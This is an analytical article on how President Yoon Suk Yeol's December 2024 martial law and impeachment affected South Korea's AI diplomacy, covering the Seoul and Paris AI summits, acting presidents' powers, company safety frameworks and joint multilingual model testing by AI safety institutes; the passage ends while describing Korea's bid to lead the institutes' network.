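# How Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law and impeachment affected Korea's AI diplomacy

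## Yoon's AI agenda and his removal from office

The AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024 was the second in a series of international meetings on the safety and governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). South Korea co-hosted it with the United Kingdom, which had held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and President Yoon Suk Yeol gave the opening speech. On 3 December 2024 Yoon declared martial law, and eleven days later the National Assembly, Korea's parliament, impeached him. Korea's AI diplomacy lost its chief sponsor less than two months before the third meeting, the AI Action Summit in Paris.

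### What Yoon and his guests promised in Seoul

In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoon named safety, innovation and inclusivity as his aims. Safety meant limiting the harm AI might do to society and democracy, and he mentioned deepfakes and the digital divide. Innovation meant free and open research, which he expected to bring growth and help with problems such as climate change. Inclusivity meant that people should benefit from AI wherever they live and whatever they earn. Yoon linked these aims to his earlier calls for new digital norms at the UN General Assembly, New York University and the Sorbonne, and to the "Digital Bill of Rights", a set of five principles his government issued in September 2023. At home he went on to chair the National AI Committee, which began work on Korean AI policy in September 2024. A successor body replaced it a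 year later, under the next president.

His most concrete pledge was that Korea would found an AI safety institute, a government-backed body for studying and testing AI risks, to serve as "a node of the global network" of such bodies. In the version of the speech reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon*, the institute would simply join that network. The Korea AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024, six days before Yoon declared martial law.

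Even at the height of Korea's AI diplomacy, the leader-level part was a single video conference, which Yoon and Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, chaired on 21 May. The heads of the other G7 governments, Singapore and Australia took part, along with international organisations and companies such as Samsung, Naver, Google and OpenAI. Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and its British counterpart hosted an in-person meeting of digital ministers in Seoul the next day, while the Korean foreign ministry ran a parallel AI Global Forum on the same site. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the event a "mini summit" and noted that attendance and press coverage were lower than at Bletchley.

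The two-day summit produced four texts. The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They included Yoon's three aims as "interrelated goals" and supported creating safety institutes and links between them.

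The same leaders endorsed an annex, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. Their proposed steps included sharing information about models and building tests together, "where appropriate".

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on the second day, among them India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Their ministers planned to identify risk thresholds, the points at which an AI model's capabilities would pose severe risks unless developers add safeguards. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. Chinese officials joined the ministers' discussions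 in person, but China did not sign the statement.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies from places including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, highlighted the strictest clause, which committed each company to state its thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them.

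Three of these promises were due by the Paris summit. The companies were to publish their frameworks before it, and the ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready to discuss there. The ministers also looked forward to the final version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, written by an independent expert panel. An interim version had appeared just before the Seoul summit. The network of institutes had no deadline.

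The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the ministers' statement as an agreement to develop shared thresholds, but in the text the ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". None of these commitments rested on a treaty, and none required a Korean president to sign or ratify anything further. The company pledges in particular continued outside Seoul. The British government kept the list of signatories, and its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new names as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened and while Yoon was suspended.

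A president could still have helped carry the Seoul results forward. Lee Jong-Ho, Korea's science minister at the time of the summit, had said that Korea and Britain would take them to France, and Yoon, having opened the Seoul meeting, would have had a personal reason to ask in Paris what had become of them. This is an inference, since Yoon never attended the Paris meeting, and two facts weaken it. Sunak, his co-chair in Seoul, had lost office in 2024 and would not have been there with him. France was also already planning a different kind of summit, and in the spring of 2024 French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. Yoon himself had begun to widen the agenda beyond safety, a change that critics thought diluted the summit series and that CSIS defended only in part.

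### Who held presidential power

Article 77 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 1987) allows a president to proclaim martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency, but requires the president to lift it if a majority of all National Assembly members request it. Yoon proclaimed martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and soldiers and police tried to keep lawmakers out of the chamber. Of the 300 members, 190 got in and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon withdrew it about six hours after declaring it. He has since maintained that he wanted to warn the opposition-controlled parliament, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026).

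The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December. The motion needed 200 votes, but only 195 members took part because nearly all of his People Power Party stayed away. On 8 December the party's leader, Han Dong-hoon, announced that Yoon would keep out of state affairs, including foreign affairs, until he resigned early. The constitution has no provision for such an arrangement, so Yoon kept all his powers, and on 12 December he vowed to fight on. That week, foreign governments that had business with the Korean president could not be sure whom to contact.

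The second impeachment motion passed on 14 December with 204 votes in favour and 85 against. An official impeached by the Assembly may not exercise power until the Constitutional Court rules, and Yoon's suspension began at 7:24 that evening, according to The Korea Times (2024). Three men served as acting president over the next six months, one of them twice.

| Period | Who exercised presidential power | His own post | How the period ended |
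|---|---|---|---|
| 14–27 December 2024 | Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | The Assembly impeached him with 192 votes |
| 27 December 2024 – 24 March 2025 | Choi Sang-mok | Deputy prime minister and finance minister | The Constitutional Court reinstated Han |
| 24 March – 1 May 2025 | Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | He resigned to run for president |
| 2 May – 4 June 2025 | Lee Ju-ho | Deputy prime minister and education minister | An elected president took office |

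The Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 fell midway through Choi's acting presidency, when he was also acting prime minister and finance minister.

Yoon remained president in name until 4 April 2025, when all eight sitting justices voted to remove him. A successor had to be elected within 60 days, and Koreans voted on the last possible day, 3 June. The winner was Lee Jae Myung of the Democratic Party, the main opposition under Yoon. His term began the next morning, without the preparation period that a scheduled election allows, as the constitutional lawyer Won (2025) points out in *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea*.

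Lee Ju-ho had become acting president only because Choi, next in line after Han, resigned on the night of 1 May, moments before the Assembly was to vote on impeaching him. If Lee Ju-ho had also left office, the acting presidency would have passed to the minister of science and ICT, whose ministry had hosted the Seoul ministers' meeting.

### What an acting president may do

On paper, an acting president has nearly all of the president's powers. Article 71 of the Constitution provides that the prime minister, and after him the other ministers in a legal order of priority, "shall act for" a president who cannot perform his duties, and it lists no exceptions. Articles 66 and 73 make the president the representative of the state abroad and give him the power to conclude treaties and to send and receive envoys. On the day of the impeachment, The Asia Business Daily's *Who Will Act as Interim President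 if Yoon's Impeachment Bill Passes?* listed command of the armed forces, treaties and the veto among the powers that Han would inherit, but the paper expected him to use only the minimum needed to keep the state running because he was a suspect in the martial law investigation.

The parties soon disagreed over the limits of Han's powers as acting president. On 19 December he vetoed six opposition bills. Jung (2024) noted in *South Korean acting president Han vetoes 6 contentious bills* that an acting president had used the veto only once before, in 2004. The more serious dispute was over the Constitutional Court. Three of its nine seats, all for the Assembly to fill, were empty. Removing a president takes six votes, so a single dissent among the six remaining justices would have kept Yoon in office.

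Kweon Seong-dong, floor leader of Yoon's party, argued that an acting president could appoint justices when the presidency was vacant but not when the president was only suspended. The Korea Times' *Rival parties at odds over role of acting president* (2024) reported that he also accused the Democratic Party, which now wanted the seats filled, of having taken the opposite view during President Park Geun-hye's impeachment. Han refused to appoint the Assembly's three nominees until the parties agreed, and the Assembly impeached him the next day. Choi then appointed two of the three. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled unanimously that Choi's refusal to appoint the third violated the Assembly's rights, but he still did not make the appointment.

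Han reversed course after his return. On 8 April he appointed the missing justice and nominated two more for seats that the president fills by his own choice. Cha Jin-ah, a law professor at Korea University, told The Asia Business Daily that an acting president has authority only to maintain the status quo, and that choosing justices changes it. Han held that the constitution sets no separate limits on an acting president, and on 29 April he vetoed a bill that would have written such limits into law. By then the court had suspended his two nominations, again unanimously, but its interim order did not settle what powers an acting president has.

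Roughly, the rulings together suggest that an acting president must complete a formal act when the real choice belongs to another body, and is on weak ground when he uses the president's personal discretion to bind the country for years. None of the disputes concerned diplomacy, but attending a summit or endorsing a declaration as loose as the Seoul texts would not bind the country in this way. The constitution therefore did not prevent Korea from sending a leader to meetings during these months.

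Politics was a more serious constraint. Impeaching a president takes two thirds of the Assembly, but the speaker ruled that a simple majority, 151 votes, was enough for an acting president, and the Constitutional Court later accepted this. The opposition had 192 seats, so any acting president stayed in post only as long as it tolerated him, which made long trips and new initiatives difficult. Appointments also stalled. In mid-December, The Asia Business Daily's *'Personnel Vacuum' Lengthens... Korean Acting President Caught Between Ruling and Opposition Parties* listed the ambassador to China among the posts without a confirmed successor. Han had once been ambassador in Washington, but during Yoon's presidency he had concentrated on domestic affairs while Yoon took the larger role in foreign policy.

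Foreign partners reacted to the crisis before any of these limits applied. The Asan Forum's *Country Report* (2024) describes foreign policy as "a hallmark of Yoon's presidency" that the turmoil pushed aside. The US State Department postponed a conference with Korea and Japan planned for 12 December, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin dropped Korea from his last tour of the region. The conference was planned for two days before the impeachment, so it was postponed because of martial law and the instability that followed, not because Korea lacked a president with full powers. On 23 December, nine days after the impeachment, with Han as acting president, the American deputy secretary of state and a Korean vice foreign minister agreed to resume the delayed diplomatic and security meetings. Washington had strong reasons to return to normal on these alliance matters, but AI was a lower priority.

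### Yoon's legal position

According to Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026), a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection, prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reported that he is also serving a final seven-year sentence for obstructing his arrest and related offences, and that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court gave him 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law.

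## Who represented Korea at the Paris summit, and why

Science Minister Yoo Sang-im led Korea's delegation to the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. Yoon had been in custody since his arrest on 15 January, and Acting President Choi Sang-mok did not attend. Nine months earlier, Yoon had co-chaired the leaders' session at the Seoul summit. The evidence only partly supports the impeachment as the explanation for this change.

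### The halt in leader-level diplomacy

On the night of martial law, even the United States, Korea's closest ally, could not find out who spoke for the country. Chansong Cameron Lee (2025) recounts in *Martial Law and the Future of U.S.-ROK Relations* that Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul did not answer a call from the American ambassador, Philip Goldberg. A ministry official called Goldberg instead and read him the martial law declaration. Cho later told a parliamentary committee that he had kept silent to avoid misleading the United States. On 5 December, a deputy foreign ministry spokesperson sent foreign reporters a text justifying martial law, which the ministry has since disowned.

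Foreign visits were cut short or cancelled within hours of the declaration. The president of Kyrgyzstan, Sadyr Japarov, had met Yoon that day and flew home the next, with the rest of his programme cancelled. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was in Tokyo on 4 December and due in Seoul on the 5th for a summit with Yoon, according to the Swedish Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson visits the Republic of Korea* (2024), but he cancelled the Korean leg. Reuters' *South Korea martial law turmoil sparks international backlash* (2024) reported that a group of Japanese lawmakers led by former prime minister Yoshihide Suga had also cancelled a visit, and that Washington had indefinitely postponed meetings of the Nuclear Consultative Group, in which the two allies plan for nuclear war on the peninsula. A January visit by Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, and a first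 meeting between Yoon and Donald Trump were in doubt.

For a few days the disruption also affected ministers and vice ministers. Lee Hyo-jin, a reporter for The Korea Times, listed the cases in an article of 5 December (*Martial law fiasco escalates South Korea's diplomatic isolation*). Kazakhstan's defence minister cancelled a trip to Seoul. One Korean vice foreign minister cut short a tour of Spain and Germany, and the other cancelled a trip to the United Arab Emirates. Cho missed his own ministry's security forum in Seoul, where he was due to give the opening speech.

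Foreign governments had several reasons to keep their distance. Some were waiting to see whether Yoon would survive, as an adviser to Ishiba who was to travel with Suga wrote at the time. Others objected to what Yoon had done, which the American deputy secretary of state, Kurt Campbell, called "deeply illegitimate". There was also a legal obstacle, since Prime Minister Han Duck-soo could not become acting president unless the Assembly impeached Yoon, as S&P Global's *South Korea's energy diplomacy at risk as ruling party boycotts Yoon impeachment* (2024) pointed out on 9 December. The same day, five days before Yoon lost his powers, the justice ministry banned him from leaving the country. The ban ruled out summits abroad, as Siow noted in *South Korea's diplomacy in limbo after Yoon's martial law bid*, and so kept him from travelling to Paris.

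### Paralysis or continuity

Siow described Korean diplomacy as "effectively paralysed", and The Korea Times ran the headline *South Korea's summit diplomacy paralyzed*. Yang Moo-jin, president of the University of North Korean Studies, told the newspaper that a leader needs public support to advance an agenda abroad and that Yoon had lost his leverage. Benjamin Engel, a political scientist at Dankook University, thought the damage would be worst in dealings with Trump, because Korea had no leader who could fly to Mar-a-Lago and build a personal relationship. Ellen Kim of CSIS wrote that even if an interim president took over, "few countries will seriously engage with South Korea" before it had a new government.

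Kim's forecast was too pessimistic. By 18 December, four days after the impeachment, Han had spoken by phone with President Joe Biden, and on 19 December he spoke with Ishiba. In *Opening Remarks H.E. Cho Tae-yul, Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Cho (2024) told foreign reporters that Korea would maintain its foreign policy under the acting presidency. He pointed to the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which Korea was to host, and to Korea's seat on the UN Security Council.

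Chansong Cameron Lee, a research fellow at the Sejong Institute, a Korean think tank, made a stronger case for continuity than Cho, who was bound to sound reassuring. In January, Lee found "strong continuities" in the alliance with the United States. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had come to Seoul on 6 January for talks with Cho. American, Korean and Japanese forces had shared intelligence smoothly when North Korea fired missiles on 6 and 14 January. A new commander had also taken over US forces in Korea during the crisis.

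The two assessments are compatible. Those who saw paralysis wrote before the impeachment, when Korea had no acting president, and were mostly concerned with meetings between leaders. Lee was writing about an alliance with a treaty, 28,500 American troops and officials who work together every day. AI diplomacy has none of these, so the alliance's resilience is weak evidence that AI diplomacy was equally safe. Lee also expected that Korea, without effective leadership, would have to rely on technocrats and business leaders to limit the harm from American tariffs. Korea's delegation to Paris also consisted of technocrats and business leaders.

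Few assessments of the crisis considered AI. A commentary from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney mentioned it in passing, listing cooperation on the AI summits among the British–Korean projects begun under Yoon. The commentary suggested that officials in London would be "deflated" by events in Seoul, but acknowledged that its account of what foreign governments thought was guesswork.

### The UN vote on military AI

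A vote in New York on 24 December 2024 tested more directly what Korean diplomats could do without a president. The vote was on the first UN resolution devoted to AI in the military domain, which Korea and the Netherlands had written. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024) presents the resolution as building on the AI Seoul Summit and on a separate series of meetings about military AI, which the Netherlands and Korea had hosted in 2023 and 2024.

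The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. It encourages states to discuss responsible use and asks the Secretary-General to gather their views in a report focused on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. It does not cover civilian AI, the subject of the Seoul and Paris summits.

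The Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December, ten days into Han's acting presidency, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Members also voted separately on thirteen of its paragraphs, and none drew more than two votes against. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft on 6 November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia were the only opponents in that earlier vote, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Support fell by six votes between the two meetings because fewer delegations voted; opposition stayed at two and abstentions fell by one.

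The late date had nothing to do with Korea either. According to the session transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2024), the Assembly had held back several texts so that its budget committee could work out their cost.

However, the vote was an easy test of continuity. Korean and Dutch diplomats had worked on the text since early 2024 and had won more than 60 co-sponsors, so by December little remained except the final vote. The crisis did not undo this finished work, but the vote does not show whether Korea could have started something comparable that winter.

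The follow-up resolution passed a year later, with an elected president in office in Seoul, by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions. It arranged informal exchanges among states in Geneva. This time the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Korea's initiative kept its majority through the crisis and lost US support only after the change of administration in Washington.

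### The delegation in Paris

Besides Yoo, The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* named Ko Hak-soo, who chaired the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator. Choi Soo-yeon, chief executive of the internet company Naver, and Cheun Kyung-whoon, chief technical officer of Samsung Electronics, planned to attend. Bae Kyung-hoon, head of LG AI Research, was invited.

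The companies did not need a president in order to attend. Naver told The Asia Business Daily that it had its own invitation (*Choi Su-yeon, Naver CEO, Attends Paris AI Action Summit*). Choi represented Naver in Paris. The company had sent the head of its AI innovation centre to Bletchley Park and its founder, Lee Hae-jin, to the Seoul summit, so its representation in Paris was no less senior than before.

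Yoo spoke on 10 February in a session on the competitiveness and sustainability of the AI industry. He said that the world's AI systems already use about as much electricity as a country and cited studies projecting that this could rise as much as tenfold. As a remedy, he pointed to high-performance, low-power AI chips that Korea was developing and that the government wanted to install in a planned National AI Computing Center, as The Asia Business Daily's *Power Consumption May Increase Up to 10 Times with AI* reported. He also presented Korea's new AI Basic Act and its plans for AI education.

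He shared the panel with Lisa Su, Aiman Ezzat and Kim Sang-hyup. Su, chief executive of the American chipmaker AMD, promised a thirtyfold improvement in energy efficiency within five years. Ezzat, who runs the consulting firm Capgemini, described a site in India where AI had cut power use by 29%. Kim, head of the Global Green Growth Institute, an international organisation based in Seoul, expected data centres to account for half of the growth in American electricity demand by 2026.

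Yoo's subject, chips, suited both France, which wanted governments to agree on making AI sustainable, and Korea, which sells chips. In the newspaper's accounts of his remarks, he does not raise the severe risks that ministers had discussed in Seoul or ask what had become of their plans. Even a science minister with full backing from a sitting president might have chosen to talk about chips, given France's agenda.

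His bilateral meetings were with people of roughly his rank. He met Lynn Parker, a deputy director for science and technology policy at the White House, to compare AI policies and review existing cooperation. He also met Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and Singapore's minister for digital development. The talks included joint technology development, mutual recognition of standards and Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*. The American meeting shows the most, because Trump's administration, three weeks into office, was willing to discuss AI with a Korean minister who served under an acting president.

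### Did the impeachment lower Korea's rank?

Korea's representation has varied from summit to summit, and a minister has led it under an elected president too.

| Summit | Who represented Korea | Who held presidential power |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yoon by video; Science Minister Lee Jong-Ho in person | Yoon |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yoon, as co-chair of the leaders' video conference; ministers in person | Yoon |
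| Paris, February 2025 | Science Minister Yoo Sang-im | Choi, as acting president |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Deputy Prime Minister and Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon | Lee Jae Myung |

No Korean president has travelled abroad for one of these summits. President Lee left the New Delhi summit to a minister, even though he had full powers and faced no impeachment. The Paris organisers had invited Bae, the minister who led the New Delhi delegation, as head of LG AI Research. He held the same science portfolio as Yoo but ranked higher, as a deputy prime minister. The Korea Times (2026) reported that he would also co-chair, with Singapore, a ministerial council of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

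Sending a minister to Paris was not unusual either. Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi hosted the summit, and Canada's Justin Trudeau and the European Commission's Ursula von der Leyen attended, but the United States and China sent deputies, Vice President JD Vance and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. Norway sent its digital minister, according to its Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* (2025), and Slovenia did the same. Britain, which had hosted the Seoul summit with Korea, also sent a minister. Prime Minister Keir Starmer stayed away and sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, even though he had a large majority and faced no constitutional crisis.

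English-language coverage from Korea mentions no invitation to Yoon or Choi, no earlier plan for Yoon to attend and no official reason for sending Yoo. France probably did invite one of them, because the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) announced a gathering of heads of state and government. French or Korean-language newspapers may have reported an invitation.

Choi's decision about a different meeting is the best clue to his thinking. Two weeks after the Paris summit, he skipped a gathering of G20 finance ministers in Cape Town, although he was also finance minister. An official explained that he had weighed "the severity and priority of his tasks" as acting president. Ha Joon-kyung, an economist at Hanyang University, said no Korean finance minister had missed the meeting since 2008. The comparison is imperfect because diplomats quoted in The Korea Times' *Concerns grow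 over absence of Korean financial leaders at global meeting* (2025) suspected that an American boycott also played a part. Still, if Choi was too busy for his own ministry's main international forum, he was unlikely to travel to Paris for a summit on AI.

The crisis made it impossible for Korea's president to attend the Paris summit and unlikely that the acting president would. Whether it lowered the rank of Korea's representative depends on whether Yoon would otherwise have gone, and no one has documented that he planned to. His role in the Seoul summit makes it plausible, but there are good reasons not to assume it, since Starmer did not go to Paris and Lee did not go to the next summit a year later.

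### What a former co-host missed

In *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in Wellington, described the summit as two events. One was a meeting where government leaders talked with company heads and well-known researchers. The other was a large public exhibition with "low-energy" panel discussions. Macron hosted a working dinner on the evening of 10 February, which the UN Secretary-General attended. The Canadian Prime Minister's published schedule lists a plenary session and an official group photograph for leaders the next day.

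A minister may take an absent leader's seat in a plenary, so Korea did not necessarily lose its chance to speak there. It is harder for a minister to get informal meetings with other leaders. Vance's visit was an early chance to meet a senior member of the new American administration when, as Engel had complained, Korea had nobody to build a relationship with Trump. A Korean president could have asked to meet Vance, whereas Yoo met a deputy director.

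The press also paid more attention to higher-ranking delegates. *Government chiefs and tech leaders gather in Paris for AI summit*, an Agence France-Presse preview published in The Korea Times, named Modi, Vance, Zhang and von der Leyen but no Korean, even though it ran in a Korean newspaper. It would probably have mentioned a Korean president, since Korea had hosted the previous summit. President Lee later had the kind of access that Yoo lacked. In June 2026, he joined a G7 working lunch in Evian, France, to discuss the safe adoption of AI with the heads of leading AI companies.

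## What happened to the promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, governments said they would work towards shared risk thresholds, companies promised safety frameworks, and leaders called for a network of safety institutes. No threshold proposal is known to have reached the Paris summit. Most of the companies did publish frameworks. The network still exists, although Britain now coordinates it and its name no longer includes "safety". Korea's crisis explains little of this. The crisis may have mattered most in February 2025, when Korea tried to become the network's leader.

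### The governments' risk thresholds

The 27 governments and the EU that backed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) were responsible for drafting the thresholds. They planned to involve companies, researchers and civil society, and listed factors an assessment might consider, such as a model's safeguards, how well these resist attack, and foreseeable misuse. But they did not assign the drafting to a particular government or body or set a procedure for it.

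The Paris declaration contains no thresholds, and neither CSIS nor the other specialists who wrote about the summit mention a proposal. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private.

France had meanwhile built a much broader event. It replaced "safety" with "action" in the title and emphasised innovation, investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* contrasts the 100 guests from 30 countries at Bletchley Park with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries in Paris. The larger guest list made agreement harder but helped President Macron attract money, and France announced more than €109 billion of investment in its AI sector. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Campos and Touzet (2025) for the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science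 Fiction".

About 60 countries and regional bodies signed the declaration, including Korea, China and India. The text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, begins with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Its practical steps were a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network to study AI's effect on jobs. The signatories commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not add to them.

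The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the references to multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), another RUSI commentary, cites a report in The Times that Washington also wanted no mention of existential risk, the danger that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Vice President Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

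A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of 'Paris Declaration' Amid US-UK Absence* reported another interpretation, that Britain was following the United States, partly to keep American AI companies cooperating with its regulators. The British government denied following the United States.

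In Korea, The Asia Business Daily reported that the Paris declaration turned the Seoul summit's three values, safety, innovation and inclusion, into concrete plans. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, similarly describes the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Critics saw a break with both. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk from the discussions, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". A South Korean regulator agreed that the focus had moved away from extreme risks, according to *Focus of AI discussion shifting away from extreme-risk warnings*, an article by the regulatory news service MLex.

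The Korean account is fair on innovation and inclusion, but its claim about safety is much weaker. The signatories mentioned safety, alongside human rights, sustainable development and international law, but left out the severe risks that were the reason for having thresholds. The independent expert panel met its deadline, publishing its International AI Safety Report a week before the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to a back room.

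Korea's crisis is unlikely to be the reason the thresholds failed. Governments had more than six months between the Seoul summit and martial law, and no proposal from that period is known. France was planning its wider agenda while Yoon was still in office, and the United States turned against the safety agenda when its own government changed. Britain, Korea's co-host, is the most useful comparison because it had a stable government and a large safety institute but got no thresholds into the Paris text either.

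Governments have since agreed on some principles for testing AI models, but not on which test results should stop a company from releasing one. Companies that have such thresholds set their own.

### The companies' safety frameworks

Each company had to write its own safety framework, so this promise did not depend on a Korean president. The number of signatories eventually rose from 16 to 20. Shortly after the Paris summit, CSIS wrote that "many" of them had complied, but it did not give a number.

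*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American AI evaluation organisation METR, contained twelve published frameworks in December 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. At most twelve of the 20 signatories therefore met the Paris deadline, and fewer did if any of these companies published late.

Six signatories still had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral is the best-known AI developer in France, which hosted the summit where the frameworks were due. IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

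Korea's two signatories, Naver and Samsung, both published frameworks. Naver's AI Safety Framework came out in the summer of 2024, months before martial law, and METR counts it among the twelve. Samsung's framework covers on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre. METR lists it separately, and it is a poor fit for a pledge about the most advanced models, which need far more computing power than a phone has.

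A company can publish a framework and still manage its risks poorly. In January 2025 The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director* reported that SaferAI, a French non-profit, had rated the risk management of six AI companies. Anthropic scored highest with only 2.22 out of 5, and OpenAI scored 1.61. A critique by the Federation of American Scientists, cited by METR, found that the companies' risk thresholds were often too vague and their precautions not conservative enough.

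The Paris summit could have put some pressure on the companies, but Campos and Touzet pointed out that the programme had no place for them to report on their Seoul pledges. CSIS noted that none of the companies presented a framework at the event and that they showed new products instead. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on the frameworks in Paris hotels. A Korean president might have raised the matter in a speech, but France controlled the programme.

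### Korea's institute and the joint tests

Governments launched the network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired it. The Korea AI Safety Institute opened a week later in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, had attended the network's launch.

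The institute was small from the start. The Asia Business Daily reported at the opening that eight people had come from ETRI, its parent research institute. Kim planned to have 18 staff by January and eventually about 30, while the British institute already had about 130. He stressed that it would help Korean companies sell abroad and would not act as a regulator. A consortium of 24 Korean companies and institutions started work alongside it the day it opened.

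The institute's international work continued after Yoon declared martial law. In January 2025, with Yoon in custody, Kim was preparing for the Paris summit and planning a system with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao to find hidden risks in AI models. *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks* (Choonsik Yoo, 2025) cites him as saying that the Korean, British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes were jointly testing models for a presentation in Paris.

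The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) released the results at the summit in a report on testing across languages. The network examined whether evaluation results change with the language of the test and whether automated graders are as good as people. It tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

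Singapore and Japan led the main exercise. Members produced 6,000 new translations of questions from three existing test sets. The questions covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the questions in all ten languages and had another AI model grade the answers. Members' experts then checked the answers and grades in the languages they knew.

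The automated scores looked broadly similar across languages, although some categories, such as privacy, had outliers. But the human reviewers disagreed with the automated grader in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi, for which models may have less training data. A developer relying on automated scores alone could overlook unsafe answers in these languages. The evidence is limited because the published results came from a single run per language and some languages had few reviewers. The reviewers also found that their grading instructions left room for personal judgement.

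Britain led a separate test of Mistral Large's hacking ability. The test used the 40 tasks in Cybench and 13,000 prompts from a French test set, and repeated each item ten times. Korea and Japan translated the tests. The Cybench runs compared English with Korean, but the published findings cover how to organise such tests and give no scores for either language. Members had agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved time compared with their first joint exercise in November.

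Korea thus contributed to the testing but was not one of its leaders. Still, this is the clearest case of Korean AI diplomacy continuing through the crisis. Engineers and language experts could translate test questions and check answers without a decision from a president.

### Korea's bid to lead the network

Six days before the Paris summit, Science Minister Yoo Sang-im announced that Korea would propose there to take over leadership of the global network of AI safety institutes (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says*). This was an unusually ambitious plan for a minister serving under an acting president. The network's members had already intended to choose a vice-chair in Paris, so its leadership was a natural subject for discussion.

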